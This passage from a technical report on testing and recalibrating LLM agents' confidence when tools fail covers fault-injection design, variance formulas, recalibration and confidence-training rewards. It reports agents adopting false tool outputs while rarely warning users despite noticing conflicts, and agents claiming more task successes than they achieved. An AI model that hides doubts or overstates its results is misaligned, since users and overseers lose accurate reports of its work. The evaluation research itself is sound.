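The tester needs a fixed set of tasks and an environment that is frozen apart from the injected faults. Error messages, delays long enough to exceed the time limit, and silent false outputs such as the museum's old page each need their own test, because agents respond to them very differently. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), whether there was an error signal accounted for almost all of the variation in how often agents made up an answer.

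The tester runs every task at fault rates of 0, 5, 10 and 20%, asks for the agent's confidence before the first tool call and after the last step, and plots confidence and success against the fault rate. The test is worth running twice, once with the fault rate in the prompt and once without, because an agent can't adjust its confidence for a fault rate it has no information about.

In the paired-run design, the fault has to be part of the environment state, so that both runs of a frozen pair encounter it. If each run draws its own fault, frozen and redrawn pairs agree equally often, and the formula gives an environment part of zero no matter how many faults the tester injects. The fault should also occur at the same stage of every run, since *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that noise in the middle of a run did more damage than noise at the start or end for most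 models.

The tester should mix the fault rates in random order instead of running one rate per day. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a tool record containing a false code. The model repeated the code in 14 of 24 trials, but four days later, with the same settings, it did so in only 7 of 24. Chance could explain much of that difference, but so could a change at the provider.

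An injected fault also has no effect if the agent never calls the broken tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) attached two kinds of fault to particular tools, and they fired in only 71% and 74% of trials. At those rates, a planned fault rate of 20% becomes about 14%. Kraishan left out the trials in which the fault never fired. Doing the same in a calibration test could bias the sample, because runs that reach a given tool may be going better or worse than the others. To avoid this, the tester can mark the call where the fault would have struck in the fault-free runs, and compare only runs that got that far.

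### What a sound method should find

Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task when its tools work, and a fault always makes the run fail. At fault rate $f$, the system success rate is $0.8(1-f)$. If $f$ is 20% and the agent knows this, it should lower its confidence in system success from 80% to 64%, but keep its confidence that it would succeed with working tools at 80%.

| Fault rate | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
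|---|---|---|---|---|
| System success | 80% | 76% | 72% | 64% |
| Working-tool success | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Environment part of the variance | 0 | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| Model part | 0.160 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.128 |
| Model part divided by the share of fault-free runs | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The environment part is $F_0 f(1-f)$, where $F_0$ is the share of fault-free pairs in which both runs of a task succeed. Here $F_0$ is 0.8², or 0.64. The formula still holds if some tasks are harder than others, so the tester can measure $F_0$ at a fault rate of zero and use it to predict the environment part at other fault rates.

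A run that is certain to fail has no variance for the model to contribute, so the raw model part of the variance shrinks in proportion to the share of fault-free runs. Dividing by that share restores it to 0.160 at every fault rate. If a method's corrected model part rises with the fault rate, the method is attributing tool faults to the model.

With 100 tasks, five states per task and two runs per state, the standard error of the environment part is about 0.01. That is small enough to confirm the value of 0.102 at a 20% fault rate, and just small enough to distinguish the value of 0.030 at a 5% fault rate from zero.

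On the plot, success falls by 0.8 points for each point of fault rate, so an agent that knows the fault rate should lower its confidence to match. A flat confidence line means the agent ignored the rate. If the prompt omits the rate and the faults are silent, a flat line is reasonable. The agent will be 16 points overconfident at a 20% fault rate because it lacked information, though its judgment may be good.

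If every fault is visible, an agent that knows the fault rate should state 0% confidence after a faulty run and 80% after a fault-free one. If the faults are silent, it should state 64% after every run. Its average confidence is 64% in both cases, so the tester has to look at faulty and fault-free runs separately to find out whether the agent noticed the faults.

Detecting the 4-point drop in success at a 5% fault rate takes about 1,700 independent runs at each rate, compared with about 120 for the 16-point drop at 20%. The tester can use fewer runs by injecting the fault into half of them and calculating the success rate at any other fault rate as a weighted average of the success rates in the two halves. This does not work if the agent knows the fault rate and behaves differently because of it. But the tester can still ask the agent for its confidence before the run at all four rates, which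 takes only one model call each time.

### When a fault also makes the reasoning harder

The arithmetic above assumes that a fault always makes the run fail and has no other effect. Many faults still allow the agent to succeed, but it has to take more steps and deal with a longer history and misleading text.

Suppose a fault lowers the agent's chance of success from 80% to 50%, and faults occur in 20% of runs. The system then succeeds 74% of the time. The environment part is 0.3² × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.014, and the model part is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.178. The model hasn't changed, but the model part has risen from 0.160 because the agent's success is less predictable in the faulty runs. A tester who expected the model part to stay the same would wrongly reject a method that reported 0.178.

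Faults of this kind are common. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten purpose-built websites. When clicks and text entries failed at random 35% of the time, the average share of checkpoints passed fell only from 54% to 46%, because an agent can usually click again. In *AgentNoiseBench*, the agents' entropy normally fell as a run progressed, but with tool noise it stayed relatively high from mid-run onward. A method that attributes all action entropy to the model would therefore attribute part of the tool noise to it too. Wang and colleagues also saw reasoning models treat noise as a meaningful signal and build elaborate arguments on it.

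The tester can still make a prediction by measuring the effect of the fault. Running every task with the fault always present gives the 50%. The predicted environment part is $f(1-f)$ times the squared drop in each task's success rate, averaged over tasks. This attributes the whole drop to the environment, even though a better agent might have coped with the fault. The tester can check this by rerunning the tasks with a stronger model.

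Adding a harmless fault, such as an error message on a call that the task doesn't need, may also help. If that lowers success too, the agent is responding badly to the error, since it has lost no information it needed.

Methods based on entropy need testing with several kinds of false output. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu and Pedersen (2026) measured how likely the returned text was and how the agent's probabilities for its next action changed. The likelihood of the text clearly exposed incomplete outputs and some direct contradictions. Other faults barely affected this measure but still made agents more likely to choose actions that change stored data. A method tested only on cut-off outputs could therefore pass and then miss plausible falsehoods.

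### Whether agents notice the faults

An agent can lower its confidence after a fault only if it notices that something is wrong. Kraishan measured whether agents noticed faults separately from whether they recovered. Six models, made up of three pairs with a reasoning and a non-reasoning version in each, worked through 24 multi-step tasks in 1,920 trials. Each faulty trial had one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a false value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%. A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

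Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a false value. They did the same in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the test environments produce errors of their own. If reports unrelated to the injected fault are equally likely in all trials, the agents detected about 88% of the explicit errors and 44% of the false values. These figures are rough, since the judge agreed with a human coder in 86% of the cases both coded.

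At a 20% fault rate, an agent that detects 44% of silent faults and raises no false alarms should report 0% confidence on runs where it notices a fault and 70% on the rest. Kraishan did not ask the agents for their confidence, so it is unclear whether they would have adjusted it this way. The reasoning versions noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their counterparts, and telling agents to check each result made no difference to detection.

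Kraishan's results also show why a fault test needs fault-free repeats. Without a fault, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Of the four faults, the missing tool alone clearly lowered that figure, to 40%. Without the repeats, a tester might have blamed the other three for variation that occurs even when there is no fault.

An agent that relies on a false value may have had no reason to doubt it. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) tracked when evidence against an injected falsehood reached the agent in 1,191 faulty runs. In one type of fault, a flight-booking tool reports success without changing the reservation. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation back, either before or after it tells the customer that the change went through. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false value and the evidence appeared at some point. The evidence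 arrived before the agent first used the affected information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27. A tester who applies the visible-evidence rule to confidence should therefore record whether the evidence arrived before or after that first use.

### How often agents adopt false outputs

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of silent faults, and it examines what agents do with them. The researchers gave 14 models three tools and altered the part of each output that mattered for the answer. For web search, they rewrote the results for 418 factual questions to support a wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. A second language model, acting as a sub-agent, supplied summaries of papers and novels with one main claim replaced by a false one. A code executor returned wrong results for 300 arithmetic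 problems, off by a factor of up to two and with the sign reversed half of the time.

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| False output adopted | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| False output adopted where the model was right without the tool | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

The bottom row is the best evidence of overreliance, since a model has to rely on its tools for questions it can't answer alone. Agents also adopted less plausible outputs. They accepted an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, in 12.6% of search runs, and an arithmetic result wrong by more than a factor of two in 24.5% of code runs.

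No model resisted false outputs from all three tools. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false code outputs but 67.7% of the false search results. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted roughly half of the false answers. Larger models generally adopted fewer false outputs, though not with every tool. By contrast, *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that when agents consult a graph neural network (a classifier for linked data), stronger models defer to it more.

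Yang and colleagues measured adoption and accuracy, but their main results don't include confidence. Two agents can have the same adoption rate even if one repeats a false answer at 55% confidence and may be well calibrated, while the other repeats it at 95% and probably isn't. They also altered every output in the faulty condition, so their results show the effect of a fault but not how that effect changes with the fault rate.

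Agents seem to have had doubts that they didn't report to the user. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code runs in which they adopted the false result, and often wrote down the correct value. Yet across the search and code runs in which agents adopted a false output, only 4.2% of final answers included a warning. In three models, a simple classifier using internal activations could distinguish true code outputs from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. The reversed signs must have made this easier, but a confidence method using those activations might detect faults that the answer doesn't reveal.

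#### Verification prompts and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six of the models. The table shows how often the models adopted false outputs.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare outputs with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting outputs with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
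| Tell the user about conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Asking models to compare outputs with their own knowledge had the largest effect on search and summaries, but it also made them reject some true outputs. Accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, and with correct summaries from 68.1% to 63.7%. The verification prompt avoided this loss. That prompt might work better against intermittent faults, because here repeating a search returned the same planted answer.

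Reliability labels on search results, together with an instruction to consider them, had a small effect. Models adopted 70.3% of false answers labelled "Low" and 74.9% of those labelled "High". With numerical labels, they adopted 71.5% at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. An agent that believed the numerical labels would have changed its behaviour far more. These results cast doubt on the prediction that an agent will lower its confidence by the right amount once it knows the fault rate.

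Bronder's small study of Claude Opus 5 suggests the same conclusion. When a wrapper marked the record as unchecked, the model adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials, compared with 14 without the wrapper. The wrapper made the model decline to answer more often, but the model also used the record less when the record was correct. When Bronder gave it a reliable tool for checking the record, it used the tool and answered correctly in all 144 trials.

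### Does noisy search cause overconfidence?

Xuan and colleagues measured confidence in the pilot study of search and code tools mentioned at the start. The table shows the mean confidence of their model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the questions it answered wrongly in all three set-ups, with its accuracy on the full set in brackets.

| Questions | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
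| Natural Questions, with search | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA, with search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024, with code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025, with code | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500, with code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

The pattern is consistent, and a change in the mix of questions can't explain it because each row uses the same wrong answers throughout. Xuan and colleagues attribute the rise to noisy search results and the fall to the definite feedback from running code.

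The design doesn't isolate the effect of noise. The search rows use factual questions and the code rows use competition mathematics, so the task changes with the tool. The trained agents were also trained differently for search and for code. No set-up had a faulty code interpreter or clean search results, so the noise never varied within either tool.

Calibration also depends on more than confidence in wrong answers. On Natural Questions, the untrained model without search was right 15.5% of the time. If it was about as confident in its correct answers as in its wrong ones, it was overconfident by roughly 72 points overall. The trained search agent had an ECE of 0.53, so its overall calibration was probably better even though it was surer of its mistakes. On HotpotQA, the trained search agent was slightly worse, with an ECE of 0.70 compared with an estimated 67 points for the untrained model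 without search.

Another of their results is evidence against noise as the main cause. They tested the trained search agent on a further set of factual questions, first with a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018 and then with live web search, which they describe as noisier. Accuracy rose from 35% to 76%. The ECE was 0.61 with the fixed copy, but with live search it could be no higher than 0.24 if the agent was overconfident throughout. Presumably the live web contained more of the answers, and this mattered more than any extra noise.

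Xuan and colleagues also suggest another explanation, which may be better. A code interpreter reports errors, but a search engine nearly always returns something, so the agent rarely learns that a search has failed. Injecting faults could help distinguish the two explanations. If noise is the cause, replacing the search results with clean ones should reduce confidence on wrong answers. If the lack of error messages is the cause, clean results should make little difference, but a search tool that reports when it has found nothing reliable should help.

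### Experiments that vary noise and measure confidence

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the noise explanation directly. They gave models a question with one passage that contained the answer, then added two more passages that were irrelevant, related but unhelpful, or contradictory. They asked the models how confident they were each time, and analysed two 8-billion-parameter models in detail.

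Irrelevant and unhelpful passages raised average confidence, which supports Xuan and colleagues' reading. Contradictory passages barely changed confidence but made the answers worse, so they hurt calibration most, increasing ECE by 31.6% and 35.1% for the two models. A well-calibrated model should have become less confident in any condition where its accuracy fell.

However, the noisy prompts contained three passages and the clean ones only one. Some of the rise in confidence may come from having more text, and a condition with three good passages would have shown how much. The passages were also part of the prompt, so the models never chose a search and could not run another. This may not matter much for search, since Yang and colleagues found that models adopted false search content about as often when it came from the user (77.4%) as when it came from a tool (75.4%). For code, the rates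 were 1.8% from the user and 40.2% from a tool, although the two conditions differed in more than the source of the text.

A single false output can reverse an agent's belief. *ToolGate* (2026) measured how strongly an image-reading agent believed that an object was present in a picture. Its belief was 0.99 when the tool's output agreed and 0.14 when the tool falsely reported that the object was absent. A prompt encouraging scepticism raised the 0.14 to 0.46. Ordinary tool errors did less harm than this deliberate one. When the agent had the right answer before an ordinary wrong output, it changed to a wrong answer in 13.9% of cases, which the paper treats as a rough estimate.

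*StressWeb* tested larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but its only evidence about confidence is whether the agent declares the task finished. Agents claimed more successes than they achieved on the unmodified websites, and the excess grew when Bai and colleagues disturbed the sites. It was greatest when buttons were changed to require a double click, with claimed successes reaching 5.3 times the real ones. This ratio exaggerates the change in self-assessment. If an agent claims 60 successes in 100 tasks and real successes fall from 40 to 12, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 5 even though the agent's claims haven't changed. The error of the agents in *StressWeb* was that their claims fell much less than their real successes did.

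*AgentNoiseBench* covers the most models and injects both user and tool noise into customer-service, delivery and search tasks. The 24 models lost 20.8% of their accuracy on average, and tool noise lowered accuracy more than user noise did. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61% with tool noise and to 72% with user noise. Wang and colleagues tuned the noise to disrupt a strong model while leaving the tasks solvable, so it is probably harder to handle than ordinary faults. They measured entropy but did not ask the models for their confidence. An agent that stated 81% confidence on every task would have been 20 points overconfident under tool noise. AgentChaosBench tested the recognition of injected faults and did not measure confidence either.

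None of these experiments raised the fault rate in steps while recording a recent model's stated confidence, so they don't show whether such a model would lower its confidence from 80% to 64%. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested a related skill in seven recent models. Each of its 324 scenarios specifies how reliable a partner is and the cost of relying on the partner, checking its work or taking over, so the best decision can be calculated exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 57% to 82%.

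The weaker models often reacted to evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In 32 scenarios where checking cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Supplying the exact probabilities in 24 further-specialised scenarios corrected some mistakes and introduced others. At least one recent model can turn stated reliabilities into good decisions when the rules are explicit, but a tester shouldn't assume that putting the fault rate in the prompt is enough for the others to do the same.

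## Recalibrating for another environment and reporting the result

If an agent does not lower its confidence enough when its tools are unreliable, someone else can lower it with a recalibration map, a curve that converts each stated confidence into the success rate observed at that confidence. The map is specific to the environment that produced the runs. For example, the agent that succeeds in 90% of runs when its tools work and in none when they fail has a 72% success rate where tools fail in 20% of runs, so a map fitted to system success there correctly converts 90% to 72%. If the agent moves to an environment where tools fail in 2% of runs, its success rate is 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88%, but the map still gives 72%, which is 16 points underconfident. A map fitted in the second environment would make the agent 16 points overconfident in the first.

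Changing the input can cause the same problem. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a recalibration map for a small model that picks one of several named options, then changed the text to capital letters. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and the ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The old map reduced the ECE to 0.169, and a new map fitted to the altered text reduced it to 0.116, so the old map achieved 63% of the new map's improvement. For a fine-tuned model under the same change, the share was only 38%.

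### Why correcting the overall success rate is not enough

A common shortcut is to adjust the old calibration map for the new overall success rate. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) describes when this works. If a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, a diagnostic model needs only a correction for the new prevalence. Similarly, the shortcut works for an agent if successful runs look the same in both environments and failed runs do too.

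Tool faults break this condition. Suppose the agent states 90% on half of its tasks and 60% on the rest, and both figures are correct when the tools work. When the fault rate drops from 20% to 2%, the overall success rate rises from 60% to 73.5%. This multiplies the overall odds of success by 1.85, and the shortcut applies the same factor to the odds at every confidence level.

| | Tasks at 90% | Tasks at 60% |
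|---|---|---|
| Old map | 72% | 48% |
| Old map, corrected for the overall success rate | 83% | 63% |
| True success rate with 2% faults | 88% | 59% |

The correction removes much of the error but leaves the agent underconfident on the easier tasks and overconfident on the harder ones. Random faults cause failures on easy and hard tasks alike, so the old environment produced many high-confidence failures that the new one does not.

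Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, found similar miscalibration remaining after correction when the agent changed instead of the environment. The audit tested a predictor that monitors coding agents and stops a run once its confidence in the outcome reaches 95%, using agents left out of its training. Its predictions of failure were overconfident by 10.6 percentage points on average. Correcting for each agent's true success rate reduced this to 4.2 points, but for predictions of success on GPT-5-mini, the gap fell only from 18.6 to 14.2 points. Cao advises checking calibration directly on any new agent before relying on such a predictor.

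### Combining working-tool success with the local fault rate

It is better to keep the agent's reliability and the tools' reliability apart until the end. The evaluator calibrates the agent's confidence for working-tool success, estimates how often each environment state occurs in the new environment, and combines the two. If $c$ is the confidence and $z$ the state, then

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c) = \sum_z \Pr\nolimits_{\text{new}}(z)\;\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c, z)$$

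Only the weights come from the new environment. The success rates in faulty states can come from tests with injected faults. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives the general theory behind this kind of weighting, which statisticians use to apply an experiment's results to another population.

For example, suppose that search calls can time out, in which case the agent retries, or return an old page.

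| State | Success on tasks at 90% | Share of runs, old environment | Share of runs, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search works | 90% | 80% | 93% |
| Search times out | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Search returns an old page | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 80% | 87% |

This method needs little local data because a single estimate of the fault rate applies to every confidence level. If someone checks 200 local runs and finds faults in 2% of them, the uncertainty in that rate shifts the agent's predicted success rate by only about two points either way. Using the same 200 runs to fit a new map with five confidence groups would leave 40 runs per group, and the success rate in each group would be uncertain by about ten points.

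The weighted average assumes that the success rate within each state is the same in both environments. *External Validity* (2015) calls a result directly transportable if it holds in the new population without adjustment, as each state's success rate must here. The success rate after a timeout would not transfer if timeouts last a second in one environment and an hour in the other, because a retry would work only in the first. Every state in the new environment must also have occurred in the tests, which is a version of the positivity assumption discussed in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021). If the new search tool sometimes requires a login and the old one never did, the agent's success rate in that state is unknown until someone tests it.

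The formula also assumes that, among tasks with the same confidence, faults are equally common on easy and hard ones. If faults are more common on long tasks, the evaluator should use separate weights for short and long tasks. The formula requires the agent to state its confidence before it calls any tools. If the agent has already seen the tools work, its 90% confidence needs no correction, and multiplying it by 0.8 would count the faults twice and make it 18 points too low.

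Fitting a new map on local runs is better when the agent or the tasks have also changed, or when nobody can tell which state a run was in, as with unknown silent faults. It also needs only the grader's verdicts, so nobody has to attribute failures. With 2,000 local runs, each of five groups would have 400, and the uncertainty would drop to about three points. The weighted average would then have little advantage and would still depend on its assumptions.

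A small local sample can also test the weighted average. If the predicted success rate is 88% and the agent succeeds in fewer than 80 of 100 runs, one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

### Reading trouble from the run itself

A calibrator that detected tool trouble in each run might not need a separate fault rate. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, January 2026) introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), the best-known method that examines whole runs. HTC calculates 48 features of a finished run and uses logistic regression to estimate the run's chance of success from them.

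Forty-three of these features describe the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. They cover how those probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, and what they look like at the first and last steps. The other five count steps and tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks. Three test factual questions (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), four test difficult reasoning (MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam), and GAIA tests tasks that require planning and several tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE was 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.031 for HTC, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. HTC probably reduced the ECE mostly by learning that the agent rarely succeeds on that benchmark.

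They also trained the calibrator on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another. The table compares the results with those from training on the target benchmark, for the version of HTC that selects a subset of the features.

| Trained on | Applied to | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
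| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| The other seven | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

Transfer to Humanity's Last Exam failed in the same way as the map from 90% to 72%. The transferred calibrator ranked the runs as well as one trained on the exam, but its probabilities were about 50 points off. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to different reasoning patterns in multiple-choice and open questions. The equal AUROC suggests a simpler explanation, that the calibrator had learned the much higher success rate of MMLU-Pro.

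The GAIA result is the paper's main evidence for a general-purpose calibrator, and the calibrator's ECE was the lowest the paper reports on GAIA. However, its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every task would score.

HTC cannot reliably distinguish tool problems from the model's own uncertainty. None of its features uses a tool's output, error code or response time, so a tool problem affects the score only if it changes how the model writes. A retry after a timeout adds a step, but so does a model's uncertainty about what to do. An agent that correctly reads the museum's old page may write its answer as fluently as one that reads a current page. In one GAIA run, the agent gave a length as 1.3 metres when the answer was 1.8, and HTC lowered the confidence from 93% to 28%. The warning was useful, but the score doesn't show whether the agent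 misread a page or the search returned the wrong one.

Adding error codes and response times to the features might help with visible faults. An evaluator could test this by comparing scores on runs with injected faults and on fault-free runs of difficult tasks. The method also requires token probabilities, so it cannot be used on models whose providers do not supply them, such as Claude.

### Training an agent to report better confidence

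Instead of adjusting confidence afterwards, one can train the agent to state it more accurately. Xuan and colleagues did this in *The Confidence Dichotomy* with three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, which answered factual questions using a search tool over a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. One of their rewards combines correctness with the Brier score:

$$R = Y - \lambda\,(c - Y)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer at 0% confidence earns zero, and so does a correct answer at 0%. An agent can therefore avoid any penalty by giving up on a question and stating 0%. Their preferred reward, the margin-separated calibration reward, removes the overlap:

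$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-c)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta_2\,c^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If the agent's true chance of being right is $p$, the confidence with the highest expected reward is

$$c = \frac{\beta_1\,p}{\beta_1\,p + \beta_2\,(1-p)}$$

This equals $p$ only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. If $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, an agent that is right 80% of the time should state 67%. When $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, the reward is $1+\beta$ times the first formula with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$. The extra reward for being right therefore matters more than the new form of the penalty.

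The table shows the smallest model's results on 1,000 factual questions from a set that was not used in training.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Brier, $\lambda = 1$ | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Brier, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The fall from 0.610 to 0.192, or 68%, is the largest reduction with the preferred reward. On the two question sets that supplied the training data, the reductions were between 23% and 59%. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gave near-perfect calibration but reduced the number of correct answers by more than a third. The preferred reward also lowered the ECE of agents that use a code interpreter, from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the harder AIME 2024.

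Xuan and colleagues then moved the search agents from the Wikipedia copy to live web search without further training. They report that the trained agents were still better calibrated than the untrained ones, and that accuracy differed by less than a point. This is encouraging, but comparisons between the two search tools need care because live search raised the smallest untrained model's accuracy from 35% to 76%. If its average confidence had stayed at about 96%, its ECE would have dropped to about 0.20 with no improvement in its judgment. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns of this effect and also reports calibration error for only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy.

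Training can also teach an agent a level of confidence that suits only one environment. With the Wikipedia copy, the trained version of the smallest model stated an average confidence of about 56%. The same average with live search would have been 20 points too low. The study did not measure either tool's fault rate, so it leaves open whether trained agents adjust to unreliable tools. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) used a related reward in a simulated household. It repeated the training in a second environment, so it does not test transfer either.

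### Fitting to outcomes that are wrong

Recalibration and training both learn from outcomes. Hanada and Futami's recalibration experiments suggest that if those outcomes count tool faults as the model's errors, the confidence will be too low as an estimate of how often the model succeeds when the tools work. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, show how much wrong labels can affect a model. They trained a small model that reads a message and picks an option, such as the department that should handle it. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with random wrong ones and tested each resulting model on 1,065 messages with unchanged labels.

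| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 0.070 |
| 10% | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 0.064 |
| 20% | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 0.131 |
| 40% | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 0.244 |

With 10% wrong labels, the model went from overconfident to underconfident, but its accuracy and ECE barely changed, so the ECE alone would not have revealed the reversal. The size of the shift is plausible, since a model perfectly calibrated to the noisy labels would have been about 8, 16 and 30 points underconfident in the three noisy conditions.

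The experiment did not involve agents, and each noisy condition had only one training run. Khan and Misri also note that the final adjustment of the model's confidence used some of the same wrong labels, so they cannot tell how much of the shift came from training and how much from the adjustment. For an agent, label errors would also be less random, because environment faults attributed to the model turn successes into failures and rarely the reverse. This should push confidence down even more consistently.

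### A sample report

The following invented report describes an agent that looks up museum closing times. For simplicity, the agent states 90% confidence on every short task and 80% on every long one.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Success event | System success: the agent gives today's correct closing time within ten minutes. Working-tool success: it does so, or would have done so with a search tool that returned current pages |
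| Time of confidence | Before the first tool call. The prompt asks about working-tool success; a weighted average gives the confidence in system success |
| Versions | Fixed versions of the model, harness, search tool and grader; search index rebuilt daily, 2 to 11 November 2026; runs in random order over the ten days |
| Fault rate | Faults in 25 of 500 short runs (5%) and 100 of 500 long runs (20%), from an earlier check against museums' websites. A fault nearly always spoils the run |
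| Runs | 1,020 tasks, one run each. 20 runs excluded, whatever their outcome, because the evaluator's own logging server was down before the agent started |
| Attribution error | The labeller recognised 160 of 200 failures caused by injected tool faults, and wrongly blamed tools for 10 of 200 failures with working tools |
| Attribution result | The labeller blamed tools for 77 of the 250 failures; the corrected estimate is 86 |
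| Other scores, system success | Brier score 0.173, AUROC 0.66 |

The results by trajectory length use the number of calls that each task normally takes, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Short tasks (600 runs) | Long tasks (400 runs) | All (1,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in working-tool success | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| Working-tool success, corrected | 89.3% | 75.0% | 83.6% |
| Gap in points | +0.7 (−2.1 to 3.5) | +5.0 (−0.1 to 10.1) | +2.4 (−0.4 to 5.2) |
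| Confidence in system success | 85.5% | 64.0% | 76.9% |
| System success | 85.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Gap in points | +0.5 (−2.8 to 3.8) | +4.0 (−1.6 to 9.6) | +1.9 (−1.2 to 5.0) |

The agent is close to calibrated on short tasks. It may be overconfident on long ones, but 400 runs are too few to be sure. If an agent reported its confidence at every step, its results would also need to include a score such as the TC-ECE and the gap at each step.

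Several published standards call for parts of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for the model version, the number of runs and intervals. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds the conditions for resetting the environment and separate counts for different kinds of outcome. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls for logs detailed enough to replay a run and attribute its failure.

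### When an entry is missing

A reader can often work out how much a missing entry could matter. If the sample report did not define success, a reader might compare the agent's stated 86% with the 75% of runs that succeeded and conclude that the agent was 11 points overconfident, although the gap is only 2.4 points when measured against working-tool success. When a report doesn't define success, a gap no larger than the likely fault rate is weak evidence about the agent's judgment. If the report defines system success and gives the fault rate but omits working-tool success, the reader can estimate it by dividing system success by the share of runs without faults. In the sample report, faults affected 11% of runs overall, and 75% divided by 0.89 is 84%, close to the corrected figure.

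A report that doesn't state when the agent gave its confidence can still support a claim about the average gap. However, the agent's Brier score and AUROC can't be compared with another agent's, because one of them may have given its confidence after seeing an outage.

If the versions or the fault rate are missing, the result applies only to the environment as it was during the test, and nobody can adjust it for another environment. It may also be impossible to tell why tasks failed. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), two systems failed on the same 28 prompts, and the records were not enough to tell whether these tasks were hard or something they required was unavailable.

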